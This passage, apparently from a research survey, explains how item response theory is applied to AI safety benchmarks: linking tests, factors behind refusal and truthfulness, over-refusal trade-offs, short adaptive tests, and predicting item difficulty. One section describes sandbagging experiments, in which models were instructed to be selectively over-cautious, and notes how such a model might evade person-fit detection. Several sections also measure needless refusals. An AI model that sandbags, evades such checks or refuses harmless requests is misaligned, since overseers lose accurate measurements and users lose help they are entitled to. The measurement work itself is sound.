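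Repeating the same items is another way to collect more responses. If a model complies with a particular request one time in a hundred, a single attempt will almost always miss it, but a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of catching it. Repetition also shows whether failures are spread across items or concentrated in a few. A failure rate of 0.1% on 1,000 items could mean that the model has a 0.1% chance of failing each item, or that it always fails one item and never fails the rest. A hundred attempts per item would produce about a hundred failures in either case, but they would be scattered across many items in the first case and all on one item in the second.

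In the second case, the hundred failures establish one finding, that the model fails this request. They are very little evidence of how many other requests would also make it fail, and measuring that requires new items.

### Linking old and new tests

New tests break the record, because a score of 60% on this year's benchmark isn't comparable with 99% on last year's. Linking puts both on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks with the formula

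score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the 2PL with a whole benchmark in place of an item. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and the model's average score on the benchmark replaces its probability of passing an item. The dataset has 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excludes any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

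Models that took both tests link the old test to the new one. Suppose the old test has difficulty D = 0 and both tests have a slope of 2. A model that scores 95% on the old test has a log-odds of about 3, so its capability is 1.5. If it scores 27% on the new test, its log-odds there is −1, so the new test's difficulty must be 2. A later model that takes only the new test and scores 50% therefore has a capability of 2. An older model that took only the old test and scored 88% has a capability of 1, so the later model is one unit ahead, even though the two models took different tests.

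Saturation also makes the link less reliable. If the first model's score of 95% should have been 97%, its estimated capability rises from 1.5 to 1.74, and the estimates of the new test's difficulty and the later model's capability rise with it. The same two-point error near 50% would move them by only 0.04. For this reason, the current version of the index based on this work includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Few models scored in that range on Anthropic Red Team. AIR-Bench, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio are better candidates for linking, since no model in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues scored above 95% on any of them.

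When nearly every model fails a new test, the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The best time to link two tests is while some models score in the middle range on both. This is easier with a test whose items vary widely in difficulty. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model has to gain about 35 points on this scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty and a steeper slope. WeirdML separates models of similar ability less sharply but should remain useful for longer.

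Ho and colleagues used average scores, which let them include benchmarks without published results for individual items. But this makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same.

The assumption of a single capability is less plausible for safety. Even in Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability across all six of their benchmarks, the model Amber-6.7B's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose during training while its actual score fell. This happened because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement. A linked safety scale that pooled refusals, truthfulness and needless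 caution could hide a decline in the same way, so each of the three needs its own scale and its own chain of overlapping tests.

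## What eight safety benchmarks measure across 192 models

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed their response matrix of 192 models and eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measure at least two separate tendencies, and probably three. If refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth all depended on one tendency to behave safely, a single scale would be enough, and evaluators could average the benchmarks without losing much. The researchers also found that models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones.

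### The items and their judges

The researchers collected one response per item from each model, at the setting that minimises randomness, and scored it with the judge that each benchmark's designers prescribe. They dropped 188 of the 5,255 items because they had no usable answers or every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
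| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
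| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | String match | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity score | 817 |

Some judges' verdicts are more stable than others. When the researchers collected responses to selected items a second time, a model's results typically changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items. TruthfulQA's judge converts a similarity score into a pass or fail, so a slight change in wording can reverse the result. A TruthfulQA difficulty fitted to one response per model is therefore quite noisy.

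Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark. They preferred it to the 1PL model partly because their short tests rely on differences between the items' slopes.

### From eight abilities to three factors

The fits estimate eight abilities for each model, one per benchmark. Factor analysis tests whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, can explain why some of these abilities are correlated across models.

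Suppose a single factor explains the correlations among benchmarks X, Y and Z. Each benchmark has a loading, which in this simple case is its correlation with the factor. If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7, the correlation between two benchmarks should be the product of their loadings: 0.72 for X and Y, −0.63 for X and Z, and −0.56 for Y and Z. The share of variance that the factor explains is the average squared loading, here 65%. With eight benchmarks, eight loadings have to reproduce 28 correlations, and if no choice of loadings comes close, one factor isn't enough.

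Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran this analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. These percentages describe differences between models' benchmark abilities, not how well three factors predict individual responses.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlations between their abilities |
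|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | 0.89 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 for each of these with OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

Extra factors always explain more variance, so the researchers used several criteria to decide how many to keep. The comparative fit index, which should exceed 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding factor in random data. One version kept three factors and another kept two. RMSEA, which measures how badly the factors reproduce the correlations, should be below 0.06. It was 0.32 with one factor and never reached the target.

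Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four abilities directly to the item responses and tested them on AI models left out of the fit. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual results was 66.0% with one ability, 67.4% with two, 68.1% with three and 68.4% with four. Most of the improvement came from the second ability, and the two-ability model scored best on the Bayesian criterion. They therefore treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and the third as additional detail.

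The contextual harm factor looks the weakest. It rests on two benchmarks, the only ones in the suite scored by string matching. String matching looks for set phrases, so two models that refuse equally often can get different scores if one words its refusals unusually. The factor may therefore partly reflect how models phrase refusals. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model would test this. If models' abilities on AdvBench then correlated with their abilities on HarmBench, the string-matching judge was probably responsible for the separate factor.

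The name "truthfulness" is also imprecise, because that factor includes Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. Do-Not-Answer may group there because its classifier accepts careful answers as well as refusals. The researchers named all three factors based on which benchmarks grouped together, and they caution that the factors are not validated constructs.

Two benchmarks can conflict even when the factors they are grouped under are nearly independent. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at 0.01, yet AHB and TruthfulQA abilities correlate at −0.56. If each benchmark reflected only its own factor, the second correlation would be close to zero, so at least one of the benchmarks must also measure something else.

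### The same request can be hard for one model and easy for another

On a maths test, a strong model passes most of the items that a weak model passes. This pattern does not hold when a test mixes harmful and harmless requests.

Take a permissive model with a strictness of −2 and a strict one with a strictness of 3. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one both have a refusal point of 1, the strictness at which a model is equally likely to refuse or answer. With a slope of 1, the chances of a pass are:

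| Model | Harmful request (pass = refuse) | Harmless request (pass = answer) | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, −2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strict, 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In a panel with equal numbers of these two kinds of model, the harmful request has a failure rate of 54% and the harmless one 46%. Both requests look moderately difficult, although neither is moderately difficult for any model in the panel. A 1PL fit to many such pairs would do no better, because both kinds of model have the same expected number of passes. The fit would therefore assign them the same ability and predict roughly even chances of passing every item.

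Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, which avoids this problem. Difficulty then means how strict a model must be to refuse a HarmBench item, or how permissive it must be to answer an OR-Bench-Hard item.

Averages across benchmarks have the same weakness. The researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores, then tried to recover the resulting model ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items. The rank correlation was 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raised the average, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would rank first. Factor analysis can't determine how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, so anyone who wants an average that represents safety has to decide that themselves.

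### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Some models manage to avoid both kinds of error. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured needless refusals and harmful answers in 21 open models and found a correlation of only −0.03. These are four of the models' results on OR-Bench, the collection that OR-Bench-Hard comes from:

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
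|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B fit the trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both measures and Airavata-7B does badly on both.

Scoring is a more likely cause of the disagreement with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues than the small sample, which probably can't explain it. By the usual formula, a correlation of −0.03 across 21 models has a 95% interval of about −0.46 to 0.41, which excludes −0.67. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a response to a harmful prompt as a failure only if its content was unsafe, so a model could pass by giving a harmless answer. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a pass generally means a refusal, so models that refuse readily score higher on those benchmarks and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Noise may also have weakened the correlation, because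 Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed closely about needless refusals but much less about harmful content.

The strong negative correlation therefore describes these benchmarks and models. Developers can still build a model that recognises harm well enough to refuse the right requests.

### Mixtures inside a single benchmark

The analysis of eight abilities assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested this assumption on HarmBench with responses from 81 models. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The paper compared item response models by how well they predicted responses left out of the fit.

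An item response model with three abilities, one for each type of request, gave the actual results a typical probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the best model with one ability. The abilities for direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79. The copyright ability correlated less strongly with both, at 0.45 for direct requests and 0.60 for contextual ones, which makes sense because reproducing a song depends largely on whether the language model has memorised it. Even without the copyright items, two abilities predicted slightly better than one in all five tests.

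The mixture also made developers look different in misleading ways. When the audit matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, it found 13 items that one company's models still passed more often. When it matched them on ability for each type of request separately, only one remained. Some real differences may have disappeared too, since the separate abilities were estimated from the same items that the audit was checking.

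This matters for the larger study because 196 of its 296 HarmBench items were direct requests. The other 100 must have been contextual or copyright requests, so the HarmBench ability estimate mixes request types. The high correlation with SORRY-Bench suggests that this mixing did little to distort the overall ranking of models, but it could still distort the difficulty estimates for individual items.

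*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, found a similar mixture in WildJailbreak, which contains 2,000 harmful prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and 250 harmless ones. Ai2 fitted an item response model with several abilities to the answers of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was for. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. The harmful WildJailbreak prompts mostly reflected safety, while the harmless ones mostly reflected reasoning.

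The total score hides this because harmless prompts make up only a ninth of the benchmark. WildJailbreak scores correlated at 0.90 with safety and 0.14 with reasoning, ignoring signs, which depend on the arbitrary direction of a fitted scale. XSTest, which has a more even mix of harmless and harmful prompts, correlated at 0.53 with safety and 0.46 with reasoning. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, correlated at 0.06 with safety and 0.85 with reasoning. A model can fail a BBQ question because it loses track of who did what, without relying on a stereotype.

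Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that answering harmless requests is the opposite of strictness, while Ai2 found that it goes with reasoning. Their choice of benchmarks may explain the difference. Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks, so a skill such as understanding that a request is innocent could show up as reasoning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included none, so any such skill had to appear in one of their safety factors or remain unexplained. Ai2 acknowledges that different benchmarks could produce different abilities. All the models in its study date from March 2025 or earlier.

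### Traits that can be too strong

A scale on which higher is always better describes safety poorly if refusing too little and refusing too much are both failures. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one, which gives a two-sided curve that can represent both failures.

The risk-aversion item, which offers a choice between a guaranteed $10 and two gambles, has a lower limit of −3 and an upper limit of 1. The table compares its curve with a 2PL curve that has the same slope and a difficulty of −3.

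| Risk aversion θ | 2PL chance of a pass | Two-sided chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The curves are nearly the same up to the middle of the band and then separate. A failure always lowers the estimate of θ under the 2PL, but under the two-sided curve a single failure fits θ = −5 and θ = 3 equally well. An evaluator therefore needs items with different bands to tell whether a model's θ is below or above this item's band.

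The slope in the table is 1.65, although the base slope, a, is 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make narrow bands steeper with the formula

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

where r is half the band's width. Their reason is easiest to see with a model that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The band is narrower in the first case, but an unbiased model should have no trouble with either choice. Without the adjustment, a narrow band would make the curve too shallow to keep its peak at 1 and its limits near 0.5.

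A language model sets the limits by reading each item and applying a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3. Adding stronger models to the panel doesn't change the limits, because they don't depend on a reference population. But they do depend on the annotating model's judgement, which may not match what makes models fail.

To test the method, the researchers instructed twelve models to show a trait at seven different levels and estimated θ from their answers. The traits were colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. For most combinations of model and trait, the intended and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or higher. The estimates were less reliable for introversion, where the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Nemo.

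Knowing these traits helped only a little in predicting performance on six ordinary benchmarks. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which items a model would pass, and measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier ranks a passed item above a failed one. Adding the traits to inputs describing the capabilities an item requires raised this chance by 1.9 percentage points on benchmarks left out of training, and by an insignificant 0.15 points on new items from benchmarks included in training.

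The follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extends the rubrics to 28 traits and 8,376 items. A second language model, which couldn't see the intended limits, reproduced both limits exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. Every intended band reaches one end of the scale, so each item tests only one limit. Some items test for too little of a trait and others for too much, so the ideal range can be found only by combining them.

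HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard could work together in the same way. Harmful requests set a lower limit on strictness, because a model that is too permissive will answer them, and harmless requests set an upper limit, because a model that is too strict will refuse them. A safe and useful model would fall between these limits. But if models start refusing a harmless request at a lower level of strictness than a harmful one, no level reliably passes both, and the model needs to tell the requests apart by their content. Refusal isn't among the 28 traits, so the battery can't yet show how often this happens.

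### Short tests for three abilities

Because the benchmarks overlap, a much shorter suite can recover most of what they measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each factor, 75 items in all, or 1.5% of the usable suite. They chose the items using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, across 20 random splits. They compared these tests with random ones of the same length, which had the same number of items from each benchmark and used the same method to predict full scores.

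| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Choosing items reduced the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but by only 3% for contextual harm. Separate tests were useful, since replacing the 25-item truthfulness test with a single 25-item test of all eight benchmarks lowered the rank correlation for TruthfulQA from 0.73 to 0.60.

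Adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the model's answers so far, needed even fewer items for some benchmarks. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. The researchers report using 97–99% fewer items, but ten random items would give the same reduction, so the benefit of adaptive selection is its lower error.

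This advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 items. With 50, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection at estimating the full score on five of the eight benchmarks. One likely reason is that adaptive selection uses up the best items first. It also concentrates on items near a model's ability, whereas the full score counts every item equally, so a large random sample represents the full set better. Adaptive selection kept its lead longer on an average of all eight benchmarks with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. Random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones on that average.

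All these comparisons use the full benchmarks as the standard. A 25-item test that reproduces a benchmark score perfectly is no more valid than the benchmark itself. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have no evidence that these scores predict how models behave in deployment.

### Response patterns that don't fit

A fitted item response model also predicts which items each tested model should pass. Person-fit statistics measure how far its actual responses depart from that prediction. In human testing, a poor fit can mean guessing, cheating or an unusual approach to the questions, according to *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*.

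The most common statistic, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of a test-taker's responses:

l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of a pass. A strongly negative value means the pattern is much less probable than usual.

Suppose a model with θ = 0 answers four items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, all with a slope of 1. Its chances of passing are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. The log-likelihood l has an expected value of −1.89 and a standard deviation of 1.11. If the model passes the two easy items and fails the two hard ones, l is −0.88 and l_z is +0.9. If it fails the easy items and passes the hard ones, l is −6.88 and l_z is −4.5. Both patterns contain two passes and give the same estimate of θ, so neither the score nor the ability estimate distinguishes them.

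Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately changing one's performance on a test. They instructed models to be more cautious than usual on 196 HarmBench requests. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, in others only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, and in others only when a particular cue appeared. They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of 171 models behaving normally.

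A standard normal distribution would put the cutoff for l_z at −1.28. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains why this cutoff would miss too many cases. The formula for l_z needs the test-taker's true ability, but in practice the analyst estimates it from the same responses. Because the estimate is fitted to those responses, they look less surprising and the spread of l_z narrows. Setting the cutoff from real models, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, allows for this.

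| Where the model was more cautious | Flagged by person fit | Typical change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest type of harm | 90% | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| Requests with a cue | 97% | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| Every request | 35% | +1.69 |

Person fit detects a change well when it affects only some of a model's behaviour, because the model refuses hard requests while still answering easier ones. A model that becomes more cautious on all requests looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* describes a similar weakness in human surveys, where l_z detects random answers well but is worse at detecting people who give the same answer throughout.

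An earlier ability estimate can fill this gap. The researchers gave each model a 40-item test and checked whether θ had moved from the earlier estimate by more than the normal error for a test of that length. This check flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious everywhere. The two checks together flagged 94–97% of each kind of run, but using both also produces the false alarms of both.

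Comparing individual responses can reveal that a company is serving a different model under the same name, even if both models have the same ability. Of the 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in ability for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark, but the two models in such a pair still typically gave different results on 1,052 items. When the researchers collected 500 responses from each of 16 services, they correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. This check requires saved responses from the original model and an estimate of how often its results change when the same item is repeated.

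A flag is a reason to investigate a model, but it is weak evidence on its own. If 10 of 1,000 models altered their behaviour selectively, person fit would catch about nine of them and also flag 99 of the other 990, so about one flag in twelve would be correct. The detection rates may also be too optimistic, since every altered model was following an instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test a model trained to evade these checks, which could spread its extra caution over the items where it would look least surprising.

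## Estimating difficulty for items no model has answered

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from a matrix of responses, and a newly written item has no responses yet. Exam boards collect them by placing new questions, unscored, in live tests. Li and colleagues note that this can take months and several thousand examinees. Netík and Martinková (2026), in *Response-Free Item Difficulty Modelling for Multiple-Choice Items with Fine-Tuned Transformers*, add that these trials can expose questions that are meant to stay secret, and that automatic item writers can produce far more questions than anyone could try out.

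Language models answer faster than students, but exposing test items to them is a worse problem. An evaluator who wants responses from a commercial model usually has to send the item to the company that trains it, and a published item can end up in the training data of any later model. A model that has trained on an item may pass it regardless of its general tendencies, so a difficulty fitted before the leak no longer applies. It would help to know an item's difficulty before any model has answered it, or to be able to produce new items of a given difficulty.

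### Predicting difficulty from the wording

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to do both in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. They used 22 datasets containing 217,268 questions, with responses from 172 models. Most of the datasets test capabilities, but they also include AIR-Bench, TruthfulQA and tests of stereotypes and toxic language.

An ordinary 1PL fit gives every question its own difficulty, independent of all the others. Truong and colleagues replaced these separate values with one formula:

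b = w · e + k

Here e is the question's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that Llama-3-8B computes from the question and a short description of its dataset. The 4,096 weights in w and the constant k are the same for every question, so questions with similar embeddings get similar difficulties.

The paper's method fits the weights directly to the models' responses. It puts the formula in place of b in the 1PL and finds the weights that make the observed passes and failures most probable, averaging over the models' unknown abilities. Another way is to fit difficulties from the responses first, then find the weights that best reproduce them. Once the weights are known, estimating the difficulty of 1,000 new questions takes 1,000 passes through Llama-3-8B, while running those questions on all 41 models in the AIR-Bench data would take 41,000 responses.

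On held-out questions, the predicted difficulties explained the responses about as well as difficulties fitted in the usual way, but parts of this comparison are easy to do well on. The AUC, which is the chance that a passed response had a higher predicted probability of passing than a failed one, depends on telling strong models from weak ones as well as hard questions from easy ones. Other measures compare the models' estimated abilities with their average scores. When every model has answered every question, a model's 1PL ability depends only on how many it passed, so even random difficulties would put the models in the right order.

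The held-out questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions. In slides about the work, Truong and colleagues say that the predictor is effective on unseen datasets too, but a later test of a related method is discouraging. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, reused 11 of the datasets with different embeddings and this formula:

log-odds of a pass = α + u · φ(e)

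α is a model's baseline, φ(e) is a short list of question features computed from the embedding, and u says how much each feature helps or hurts that model. Shang and colleagues measured how well the predictions ranked questions for a given model, which is what a difficulty estimate has to do. The ranking was good within a dataset. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUC was much closer to 0.5, the value for random guessing. These figures are 90th percentiles across models, so for most models the ranking was worse still.

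New alignment items often differ in kind from the items a difficulty predictor was trained on. A predictor trained on refusals of direct harmful requests might work for more requests of the same kind, but we have little reason to trust it on a new kind of test, such as one of whether a model admits its own mistakes.

### Writing items to order

Truong and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write questions of a requested difficulty. In the first stage, it learned to reproduce existing questions from a dataset description and the question's predicted difficulty. The second stage used reinforcement learning with the reward

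reward = −|predicted difficulty − requested difficulty|

To produce one question, the generator writes 64 candidates and the predictor picks the one closest to the target. The average distance from the target was 0.12 on training requests and 0.15 on test requests, almost ten times smaller than after the first stage alone.

The miss of 0.15 is the distance to the *predicted* difficulty. If it were the distance to the true difficulty, it would be excellent, since it would change a 50% chance of a pass to only 54%. But the same predictor was used to compute the reward, choose among the 64 candidates and measure the result, so the measured miss leaves out the predictor's own errors. If the predictor wrongly rates long questions as hard, the generator will learn to write long questions and the measured miss will stay small.

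One check used real responses. Two generators, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, each wrote 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench, and 35 models answered them. For the eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones. With only eight models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.96. The check also compared abilities, whereas a direct test of the generators would compare the requested difficulties with difficulties fitted to the responses.

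Generated questions can be faulty too. One published example asks for the equation that relates a reaction's rate constant to temperature, and options B and C are the same correct formula. A model that picks the one not named in the answer key will be marked wrong, which makes the item harder than its wording suggests.

The paper's savings in test length come from adaptive testing. In simulations with 200 test-takers, choosing questions by Fisher information reached 95% reliability with an average of 53% fewer questions than choosing at random, and up to 86% fewer. On AIR-Bench, reaching that reliability took 31 questions from the full bank of 5,236, while 31 questions from a much smaller bank were not enough. An adaptive test needs items with difficulty close to each model's ability, which is the main argument for having a generator.

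### GETA: tests that follow each model's limit

Jiang, Yi and colleagues applied the idea to alignment in *Raising the Bar* (2024) with GETA (Generative Evolving Testing of vAlues). They started with 15,000 items from 12 existing datasets, split equally among social bias, ethics and toxicity, and tested eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaMA-2-7B.

GETA uses the 2PL. A biased or toxic response or a wrong moral judgement counts as a failure, and Jiang and colleagues call θ a model's "value conformity". Conformity, difficulty and discrimination are hidden variables: nobody observes them, so the method has to infer them from responses. It does this with three neural networks:

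- The first estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from the models' responses to it.
- The second estimates a model's conformity from its responses and the parameters of the items it answered.
- The third, a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, writes an item to match a given difficulty and discrimination.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the item texts x and the responses y together. If d stands for an item's two parameters, the bound is

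E[log P(y | θ, d)] + E[log P(x | d)] − KL(d) − KL(θ)

E is the average over the estimated distributions of the hidden variables. The first term is high when the 2PL fits the responses well, and the second is high when the generator gives those texts a high probability given those parameters. The two KL terms penalise estimated distributions that differ greatly from a standard normal.

The test itself runs for ten rounds. In each round, GETA does the following for every model:

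1. It sets the requested difficulty to the model's current θ, where an item is most informative, and requests a high discrimination.
2. The generator writes 100 items.
3. All eight models answer them, and the first network estimates the difficulties the items actually have.
4. The ten items closest to the requested difficulty are used to update θ.
5. Items that missed by more than 0.5 go into a pool. When the pool is large enough, GETA fine-tunes the generator on it, pairing each text with its estimated difficulty.

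The last step lets the generator produce items at difficulty levels missing from the original datasets. An item that turns out much harder than requested becomes a training example of a hard item.

GETA therefore still needs responses from models. If each model answers every item four times, ten rounds take about 256,000 responses for each type of value. But unlike Truong and colleagues' generator, GETA checks each item's difficulty before using the item to score a model.

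### How good are GETA's scores?

GETA's rankings can differ sharply from those of a fixed test. On social bias, LLaMA-2-7B came last of the eight models on the original items and first under GETA. To decide which method to believe, Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with two public safety leaderboards. They also tried versions of GETA with one part removed. The table shows how closely the scores agreed with the leaderboards.

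| Value type | Full GETA | Generator never updated | 2PL fitted by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.946 | 0.903 | 0.568 |
| Ethics | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.142 |
| Toxicity | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.353 |

Updating the generator, the feature GETA is named for, made little difference. The fitting method mattered far more, as it did for the neural version of the 4PL that Zhou and colleagues used. Each figure is also based on only eight models.

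Agreement was weaker with items from datasets that GETA had not used: 0.822 for ethics, 0.718 for toxicity and 0.387 for bias. Jiang and colleagues rescaled the correlations in their main comparison to run from 0 to 1. If they also rescaled these figures, using the usual formula (r + 1)/2, then 0.5 means no correlation and the bias figure corresponds to a correlation of about −0.23.

Some of the generated items raise doubts about what θ measures. One toxicity item, with a fitted difficulty of 2.94, is a question about how to reach websites that some countries block. GPT-4 failed it in three of four attempts, while LLaMA-2-70B passed every time. Many people would see nothing wrong with answering, so the item may test caution more than toxicity. In an ethics item, the model has to name the virtue or vice shown by a masked man who doesn't care whom he kills. GPT-3.5 answered "malevolent" once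 and "vice" three times, and its conformity fell from 1.41 to 0.81 in that round. Those answers may not match the key, but they are weak evidence of bad values.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) adopted GETA's generator to avoid leaked and saturated items on a platform that compares models' values. BenchFill likewise has models answer each new item before accepting it.

### Predicting what students find hard

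Much more research has gone into predicting difficulty for people. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used questions from two American medical licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. They had models rate each question's difficulty and also judge which of two questions was harder, with about 40 comparisons per question. The best model's comparisons tracked actual difficulty more closely than its ratings did. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the comparisons into a scale, then combined it in a regression with features such as question length and signals from models that answered the questions, such as the entropy of their choices.

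The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.447 with the actual difficulties on the USMLE and 0.480 on the PANCE. Their root mean squared error on the USMLE was 0.280. Guessing the average difficulty for every question gave an error of 0.311 in an earlier contest on the same questions, so the procedure reduced the error by about a tenth.

Direct ratings of difficulty can be less accurate than always guessing the average. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with the best prompt for each model, the errors ranged from 1.40 to 2.25, compared with 1.19 for always guessing the average. The rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The models underestimated the questions' difficulty, and adding a constant to every rating corrected part of the error without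 changing how the questions were ranked.

Such a constant error matters more in a test than random errors of the same size. Suppose an evaluator scores a model on 50 items. If each difficulty is off by about one unit at random, the errors mostly cancel and shift θ by about 0.14, but if every difficulty is one unit too low, θ is also one unit too low. Comparisons between models that took the same items would still be valid, but comparisons across different sets of items would not.

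Even a perfect predictor of exam difficulty would only predict difficulty for students, and Bao and colleagues found that this was only a moderate guide to difficulty for models on competition maths. Exams also have no equivalent of refusals. The difficulty of a harmful request depends largely on what developers have trained their models to refuse. Researchers can estimate that difficulty from the request's wording only if they have results for similar requests, and new safety training can change it.

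### Three ways to start

An evaluator with 1,000 new items and no responses could estimate the items' difficulty by predicting it from their text, measuring one model's uncertainty on them, or testing a small panel of varied models.

| Starting point | Cost for 1,000 items | What it estimates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 1,000 embeddings, plus an old response matrix for training | Difficulty for the models in the old matrix, as far as wording reveals it | New topics and formats, or wrong answer keys |
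| One model's uncertainty | 1,000 to about 21,000 calls | How unstable that model's answers are | Firm habits look easy even when they are wrong |
| Eight varied models | 8,000 responses, plus scoring | Difficulty for that panel | Coarse estimates, or a panel unlike the models of interest |

Uncertainty was a moderate guide to other models' failures on maths problems, but it can't tell near-certain refusal from near-certain compliance.

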